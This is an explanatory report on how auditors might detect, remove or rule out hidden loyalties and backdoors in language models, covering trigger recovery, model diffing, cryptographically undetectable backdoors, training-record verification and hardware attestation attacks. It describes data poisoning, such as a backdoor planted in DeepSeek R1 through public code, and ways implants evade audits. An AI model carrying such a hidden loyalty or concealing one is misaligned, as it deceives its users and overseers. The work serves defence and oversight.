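The researchers tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. One, like the model in the auditing game, exploited the biases of reward models, and the lens produced the words "reward" and "bias". For the other, which was disposed to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". If a model loyal to A reviewed a rival's software, the lens might similarly produce A's name where nothing in the task suggests it. The lens can also exchange the representations of two words without changing the rest of the activation, so an auditor could swap A's name with a control and see whether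 the model's decision changes.

The researchers call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it covers only single-token words, which excludes many names, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the model's layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the part the lens describes. A preference there could influence the model's choices without the model ever being ready to put it into words.

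Finding a feature that detects a backdoor's trigger doesn't show that the feature causes the backdoor's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German when they see a certain sequence. Some internal features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain features in the residual stream did stop it. Similarly, a feature that responds reliably to A's name could be irrelevant to any favoritism toward A.

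*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an implant of the kind that ordinary model diffing would miss. Gaperon-8B, an open model, acquired a harmless trigger during pretraining that makes it switch from English to French. The trigger's signal travels through the model separately from the normal representations of language, so someone looking for signs of French in the intermediate layers would not find it. An auditor searching for a concept of "loyalty to A" may have the same problem, since a narrow implant could affect the model's decisions without using its ordinary concept of A.

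### Recovering triggers without a clean model

When a loyalty depends on a code word, an auditor could try to recover the code word from the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a way to do this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, using the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that created the backdoor. The researchers give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. The model often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning, including some that contain the trigger. The method then collects phrases that recur in this text and tests each one as a possible trigger.

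A real trigger leaves several signs. The model processes the rest of the prompt with little attention to the trigger, its next words become more predictable, and its answer departs from the one it would normally give. The method combines these signs into a score, averaged over a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

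The three terms measure the three signs for phrase $x$ and prompt $p$, and the Greek letters set their weights. A low score suggests that the phrase is a trigger. The researchers then add the ten lowest-scoring phrases to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The method detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It sometimes worked without the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger also activated many of the backdoors.

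These results are encouraging for an auditor without a clean reference, but they come from backdoors introduced during fine-tuning. The marker before a user's message prompts the model to reproduce conversations. Most pretraining documents contain no such marker, so the technique might not recover an implant from pretraining. Memorization isn't guaranteed either, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it when they tried the method on their own backdoored model.

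Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed trigger phrases and left triggers that depend on context to future work. A loyalty is more likely to depend on context, such as whether the user works for one of the principal's opponents. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind, which depend on meaning rather than exact wording. Although they already knew what the backdoor made the model do, their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

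### A safety prompt as a substitute reference

An auditor without a base checkpoint can still compare the suspect model with another reference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes adversarial decoding, which amplifies the logit differences between a suspect and a reference, much as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This can bring out words the suspect would otherwise almost never produce. On AuditBench, adversarial decoding did about as well as the weight-based method from the same research. The researchers report that it also works when a model with a safety prompt replaces the base model as the reference.

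The natural choice for that reference is the suspect itself. The auditor runs it once normally and once with instructions to behave safely, then computes

$$d(t \mid x) = z^S(t \mid x) - z^S(t \mid \text{safety prompt}, x).$$

Both sides of this comparison use the same weights, so there is no earlier checkpoint in which an implant could hide. But the reference also has any loyalty the suspect model has, so the method works only if the safety prompt changes how that loyalty shows.

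Suppose the suspect picks company A 62% of the time. If a safety prompt that asks for fairness lowers this to 53%, the difference is 9 points. If the model still picks A 62% of the time, perhaps because it treats A's superiority as a fact, the difference is zero. The prompt may also change many behaviors unrelated to A, such as how readily the model refuses requests, so the auditor would again need to compare A with matched controls.

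The researchers suggest that the safety-prompted version works because fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant words but leaves them recoverable. If a model learned favoritism in pretraining, that suppression may never have happened. AuditBench can't show whether the method would find such favoritism, because its hidden behaviors were all added in later training.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

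Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better tools won't help auditors detect some backdoors, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true. The failures so far, though, might only mean that auditors need better tools.

One of their results applies to any classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories, and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who can query both the backdoored model and the original cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, because finding one would mean forging a signature. A clean reference would therefore not help an auditor who could compare only outputs. An auditor with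 access to the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

For a simple type of model that uses random Fourier features, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with its complete weights and training data. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which means roughly that nobody can quickly find a hidden periodic pattern in noisy data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a complete record of the training data would not reveal the attack. A similar result holds for small neural networks with random features, under a different assumption.

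The proofs about auditors with full access to the weights do not cover large language models trained in the ordinary way. They show that no detector can work on every model, which is much weaker than showing that auditors can't find the loyalties someone is likely to implant. They also concern backdoors that almost never activate without a secret. If a model picks A 62% of the time in ordinary questions, 134 questions will probably reveal it, whatever cryptography the attacker used. A strategic loyalty falls between such a backdoor and such a bias, because it has to affect real decisions often enough to be worth having.

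A developer may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the structure of the correct answers for this purpose. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function $f$ over a finite set of inputs. For any random input $r$,

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

To avoid asking the model about $x$, which may contain a trigger, the developer asks about $x + r$ and $r$ and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these inputs is random on its own, so the attacker can't control it. If the model is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the result is right at least 99.8% of the time, and repeating the procedure with new random inputs makes it more reliable. The researchers prove related results for functions close to linear or polynomial ones, and for some others, without needing access to the model's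 weights.

This reply to the impossibility result is sound but narrow, because no formula of this kind can determine which supplier a hospital should choose or whether a politician deserves praise. The closest equivalent for a language model might be to paraphrase each question before asking it. That could remove a code word but would preserve a condition based on the question's meaning. The method also assumes that the model is rarely wrong, so it couldn't correct a preference that affects most of the model's answers about A.

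Removal has had some success with language models too. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) reports a method that adds backdoors with known triggers, so that the unknown backdoor becomes linked to them, and then trains the model to respond normally. Afterward, the original triggers worked only 4.41% of the time on average, and the model's performance on normal tasks stayed within 0.5% of its original level. The researchers could measure this because they knew the original triggers. A developer with a suspect model would have no known triggers to test, and so could not tell whether the method had removed a loyalty, missed one, or had nothing to remove.

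## How can an auditor establish that a reference is clean?

When a company gives an auditor a file and calls it a clean base checkpoint, it is making four claims. The auditor may have excellent evidence for one of them and none for the other three.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the named checkpoint | Hashes and digital signatures | Someone substituted another model's weights |
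| It came from the declared data, code and starting weights | Tests for memorized data, re-running parts of training, hardware attestation | The company wrote the training record afterward |
| Nothing undeclared went in | Exact replay of every training step | Training used all the declared documents and a few hundred others |
| What the company declared carries no allegiance | Searching the data, testing the model, checking earlier models in the lineage | A declared document or ancestor model favors company A |

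A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, so two people can confirm that they hold the same weights by comparing a few dozen characters. A digital signature proves who vouched for the hash. Hashes and signatures show whether the file is the named checkpoint, but they don't support the other claims, because a model with an implanted loyalty can be hashed and signed like any other. If an insider replaced the base checkpoint before the company signed it, the signature would certify the replacement.

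### Testing a training record

To check where a checkpoint came from, an auditor needs a record of its training and a way to verify that record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol in which the developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor repeats only small parts of the training and otherwise relies on tests that need less computation, because a government that routinely repeated entire runs would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

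It starts before training does. The developer computes a random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, the $d_i$ are the documents, $\circ$ joins strings, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the documents. Without this rule, a cheating developer could choose "random" initial weights close to the final ones, or invent documents that push the weights wherever it likes. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, and therefore the initial weights and the document order, so the developer can't easily find a false dataset that fits the real checkpoints.

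The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint has memorized the text that supposedly came just before it. For a document $d$ and checkpoint $W$, the measure is

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W),$$

where $L$ is the model's loss and $d'$ runs over documents held out of training. Choi and colleagues found that $M$ peaks right after the model trains on a document and then gradually declines. If the developer spliced two training runs together, made up intermediate checkpoints or skipped some of the declared data, the expected pattern breaks. The auditor also looks for places where the weights moved unusually far between checkpoints, and re-runs those segments.

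With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any re-running. The researchers tried them on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to one billion. Memorization was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training. That weakness is a problem because experiments with late documents suggest that an implant may need less material at that stage.

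Undeclared additions are the main gap. When Choi and colleagues secretly added GitHub code amounting to 5% of one segment, the memorization test didn't detect it, because an auditor can't test for documents that nobody has declared. But the weights had moved noticeably further than usual, and re-running the segment exposed the difference. That 5% was about 25 million tokens, however, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments would make up less than 0.1% of a segment. An attacker could also leave out some declared data so that the weights move a normal distance.

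The researchers acknowledge that their protocol can't yet catch small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data don't exist in advance. Passing the protocol is therefore good evidence that a checkpoint came mostly from the declared data, but it does little to rule out that something else went in.

### How many segments to re-run

An attacker who knows which segments look suspicious can avoid them, so the auditor should also re-run some at random. If someone altered a fraction $p$ of the segments and the auditor re-runs $k$ of them, the chance of including at least one altered segment is about

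$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 300$, this is $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$.

| Share of segments altered | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The number of segments the auditor must re-run depends on the share of altered segments, $p$, and hardly at all on the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 re-runs would repeat only 0.3% of the training. But the attacker chooses $p$. If all the tampering is in one of $N$ segments, re-running $k$ of them has a $k/N$ chance of including it, so the auditor has to repeat 95% of the run to have a 95% chance.

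An auditor who knows where tampering is likely can check far fewer samples. Mid-training accounts for about 1.6% of the tokens in Olmo 3's base training. If an insider altered a tenth of that stage, an auditor would need to sample about 1,800 segments from the whole run for a 95% chance of drawing at least one altered segment, but only 29 from mid-training alone.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into a working protocol. The developer divides training into short segments and, at the end of each epoch (a pass through the data), publishes a single hash that covers all of that epoch's checkpoints. The protocol then chooses which segments the auditor will re-run, using randomness that did not exist before the hash was published, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain. A developer who knew the choice in advance could train those segments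 honestly and fabricate the rest.

The detection rates roughly matched the formula. The experiments also showed that re-running is necessary, because none of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried could distinguish honest training from some fabricated runs that copied their training statistics from genuine ones. Each spot-check took under 1.5 seconds, but the auditor also needed their own reference run, so the full audit took 1.5–2.3 times as much computation as retraining. The experiments used networks with only 100,000–500,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than even a small language model.

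The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes an altered segment after re-running it. This assumption is reasonable when the whole segment is fabricated. But if someone only added a few documents, the weights might be so close to the expected ones that the auditor attributes the difference to hardware. If the auditor recognizes an altered segment only half the time, the number of re-runs needed at $p = 1\%$ doubles to about 600.

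### Getting the same weights twice

The auditor has to allow for some difference between runs because computers round. After each addition, a processor rounds the result to the nearest number it can represent, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits. Different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the resulting discrepancies grow over thousands of training steps. Two untampered runs with the same data and seed can therefore end with different weights, and an auditor can mistake the effects of minor tampering for rounding differences.

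*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the discrepancies that arise when an auditor repeats the developer's training on different hardware. The developer trains with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each layer's computation, which removes most discrepancies. The two machines could still round a value differently if it is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. The developer logs the rounding direction for those values, and the auditor copies it. In tests, the auditor needed to correct no more than about 25 roundings per training step.

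When training can be repeated with exactly matching weights, two parties can use hashes to find where their runs first differ. Each party arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a tree whose top hash covers the entire run. If the top hashes match, so does every checkpoint. If they don't, the parties work down the tree, halving the range each time, until they find the first checkpoint that differs. For a million checkpoints, this takes 20 comparisons. A court or regulator can then examine that stretch of training without repeating the rest.

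The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor. Training took the developer 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3–1.7 times as long. The largest model was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare rather than trained from scratch. They left training across many machines to future work. The auditor has to repeat the whole training run, and at least one auditor has to be honest.

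Later work avoids the logs by making every machine do its arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduces a library for this, RepOps, which made training a Llama model with about a billion parameters take around 60% longer. In the paper's scheme, several parties carry out the same training, and a referee settles any disagreement by repeating a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, which an ordinary computer can do. But if every party is dishonest, the referee accepts a false result.

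In September 2026 Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, released a language model built to be checked in this way. The model, described in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Its developers published the complete pretraining data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer graphics card or a Mac and compare the result bit for bit. The comparison allows no tolerance, so an undeclared document in that step would show up as a different hash.

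Exact replay is the only method here that could show that nothing undeclared went into pretraining, but only if auditors replay every step. Each step of Open-1B's training used about 4.7 million tokens, so the 250 poisoned documents would easily fit in one step, though they might not work if the model saw them all at once. An auditor who replayed 300 random steps would have a 0.4% chance of including that step. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to cover the whole run between them. A coordinator would need to assign the steps, because auditors who chose at random would need close to a million replays to cover every step.

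Reproducible training cost about five times as much as ordinary training on the same machines. The team could afford to train Open-1B on only a tenth as many tokens as a comparable open model used, and Open-1B does worse on benchmarks. RepOps is also proprietary, so an auditor who replays a training step with it uses the developer's software to check the developer's claim.

Replay doesn't test whether the declared data would implant a loyalty, and Donaghy and colleagues say that their method doesn't remove biases. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by putting malicious text in public code repositories that its developers used for training. A perfect training record would have listed that text, and every replay would have matched.

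### Proofs from cryptography and hardware

In principle, a developer could prove mathematically that it trained a model as declared, so nobody would need to repeat the training. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it covers. Proving one training step takes 15 minutes or more for a network of about ten million parameters.

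*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more modest proof, which covers only a model's test scores. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how the committed model scored on them. For the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof took 131 seconds, and checking such proofs took less than half a second. An auditor could use this to test a reference with paired questions about company A when the developer refuses to share the weights, knowing that the developer couldn't swap in a fairer model. But the proof doesn't show how the model was made, and a strategically loyal reference could score perfectly.

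Some processors could let an auditor check a training run without repeating it. They contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. An outsider can then check the signature, a process called attestation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an extension in which a second key signs any data or code loaded later for training. With complete logs, an auditor could then confirm that particular software processed particular data.

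Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing made training models with about 40 billion parameters 10–13% slower on one machine with eight of Nvidia's recent B200 processors. That is a much smaller slowdown than exact replay causes, and the models were much larger. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they assumed the hardware was secure. Large training runs also use many machines, and *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how a model was made, leaves attestation across several training machines to future work. On older equipment, where only the main processor has a protected area, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has that processor recompute a random sample of the graphics processor's work, which brings back the sampling problem.

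The hardware's security has proved to be the weak point. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between a computer's memory chips and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts identical data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so someone watching the traffic can work out secrets. The equipment can cost less than $1,000. With TEE.fail, the researchers extracted the signing keys and could run work outside the protected area while still passing Nvidia's attestation. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that such key theft "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position on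 its own processors. *TEE Anchor* judges that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

The attacks require physical access to the machine, which gives a company some protection against outside hackers. This protection is much less useful to an auditor investigating the company, because the company may own the building that houses the machine. When the machines belong to a cloud provider, the auditor has to trust the provider to guard them, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. The attestation may not even identify the provider, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025). Attestation can therefore support a claim about origin when someone independent controls the machines, but it is much weaker evidence when the suspected party does.

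### Trusting the model that wrote the data

All of these methods check that training used the declared inputs. If one of those inputs is text from another model, a flawless check proves only that the reference learned from that model. To call DeepSeek's small Qwen-based model clean, for example, an auditor would need to vouch for both the Qwen base model and the larger DeepSeek model it learned from. The auditor would also have to vouch for any models that had written or filtered data for those two. An auditor who was 95% confident in each of four such models, on independent grounds, would be only 81% confident in all four.

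Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate human-readable source code into a form a computer can run. In his example, a doctored compiler added a backdoor whenever it compiled the system's login program. When it compiled the compiler's own source code, it inserted the code for both changes into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete every trace of the tampering from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the doctored compiler would still get another doctored compiler, and reading the source would not reveal the tampering.

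David A. Wheeler's answer, called diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ the independent compiler, and write $C(s, X)$ for the program that results when $X$ compiles $s$. Assume that $A$ normally reproduces itself exactly when it compiles $s$. The test is whether

$$C\big(s, C(s, T)\big) = A.$$

The inner step compiles $s$ with $T$. The resulting compiler should do the same job as $A$, though its details may differ because $T$ translates code in its own way. When that compiler compiles $s$, the result should match $A$ bit for bit. If it does, $A$ corresponds to its source code, unless $T$ contains the same hidden trick. $T$ can be slow or full of bugs, as long as the bugs don't affect this task.

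If a model auditor does the same, replacing the suspect ancestor with an independent model and retraining the reference, the final comparison fails because independent training runs do not produce identical weights. Reproducible arithmetic doesn't help. Open-1B's steps replay exactly only because the replay uses the same data, and if a biased model had written some of that data, replaying it would be like compiling with the suspect compiler again. If a different model writes the text, the data change and the weights should change too, so the auditor can only compare how the two references behave.

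Training data is also a poor analogue of source code. A successful match in Wheeler's test traces a compiler to source code that a programmer can read and understand. People can read training data too, but nobody can reliably predict from it what a model will learn. On the other hand, Thompson's trick copied itself perfectly because he designed it to, while a loyalty that a model inherits may fade.

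An auditor who reaches a model trained from random weights on text that people wrote has no earlier model to investigate. The 2020 text collection used to train the Pythia models is close to being entirely human-written, since language models had written very little of the web by then. The auditor would still have to examine the text and test the model, because people have allegiances too, as the findings on state media show.

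### What an auditor can check today

What the developer has published mostly determines how many of the four claims an auditor can check. The "open data" column below covers models such as Olmo 3 and Pythia.

| Claim | Closed model | Open weights only | Open data and checkpoints | Open-1B's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file is the named checkpoint | The company's word | Hash | Hash | Hash |
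| It came from the declared inputs | The company's word | The developer's word | Approximate re-runs | Exact re-runs |
| Nothing undeclared went in | The company's word | The developer's word | Re-runs can reveal large additions | Exact re-runs, if auditors cover every step |
| The declared inputs carry no allegiance | Tests of the model's answers | Tests of the answers and internals | The same tests and a search of the data | The same tests and a search of the data |

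Pythia's developers also published the exact order of the training data, which let Choi and colleagues run their memorization tests on Pythia. An auditor could repeat those tests. But the developers did not derive the seed from the data before training, so Pythia lacks the strongest protection against a false record. Nearly every existing model presumably lacks it too, and nobody can add it after training.

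The best-documented models are the least like the frontier systems that auditors worry about. Outsiders have little evidence to examine about a frontier system's own base checkpoint. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5's pretraining data as large and diverse, which is probably accurate, but an auditor can't use that description to check any of the four claims. Forethought suspects that leading companies currently rely on audits of the trained model, without tamper-proof tracking of all the data used to train it.

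Disclosure laws have so far required descriptions of the data more than proof. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires a high-level summary of the datasets, including whether the developer used synthetic data. A truthful summary of a six-trillion-token corpus could still omit 250 documents that the company's managers didn't know about. Such a summary is also much less detailed than a record of which model wrote which text.

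A rule meant to establish a clean reference would require developers to publish hashes of the data and checkpoints during training, name every model that supplied weights or text, and let an outsider choose which segments of training to re-run. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US standards agency NIST write voluntary security frameworks covering the whole of AI development. They doubt that market incentives alone will produce the research and engineering needed.

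### Who keeps the records

A company's own records are useful against a rogue engineer. But if the suspected principal is the chief executive, they may be able to order changes to the logs, choose the auditor and decide what is confidential, in which case the company's signature would be no more reliable than the suspect's word.

Publishing hashes outside the company during training would solve part of this problem. Once a newspaper, a regulator and a few universities all hold the hash of a checkpoint, no executive can quietly replace the checkpoint or rewrite the data list that goes with it. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, so the company loses no trade secrets. But an executive who planned ahead could publish hashes of a false record from the beginning, so someone independent still has to re-run segments of the training to check that the record is true.

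To establish that a reference is clean, an outsider needs the data and weights themselves. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would receive encrypted checkpoints from developers and verify that they had trained on the trust's data. It predicts that developers will be reluctant for commercial reasons. A company might agree more readily if the trust held the encrypted files and a court or regulator held the key, so that neither could open them alone. Choi and colleagues suggest re-running the training on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. The company would supply the full data and weights only there.

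The auditors also need some independence from one another. *SciCheck* assumes that the person verifying the run follows the rules, and leaves corrupt verifiers to future work. The schemes of Srivastava and colleagues and Arun and colleagues need only one honest participant, so it makes sense to choose participants who are unlikely to share a loyalty. A competitor would have a strong reason to report tampering, but few companies would show a competitor their weights. If the suspected principal is a government, its own regulator shouldn't hold the only records, and at least one auditor should be based where that government has no authority.
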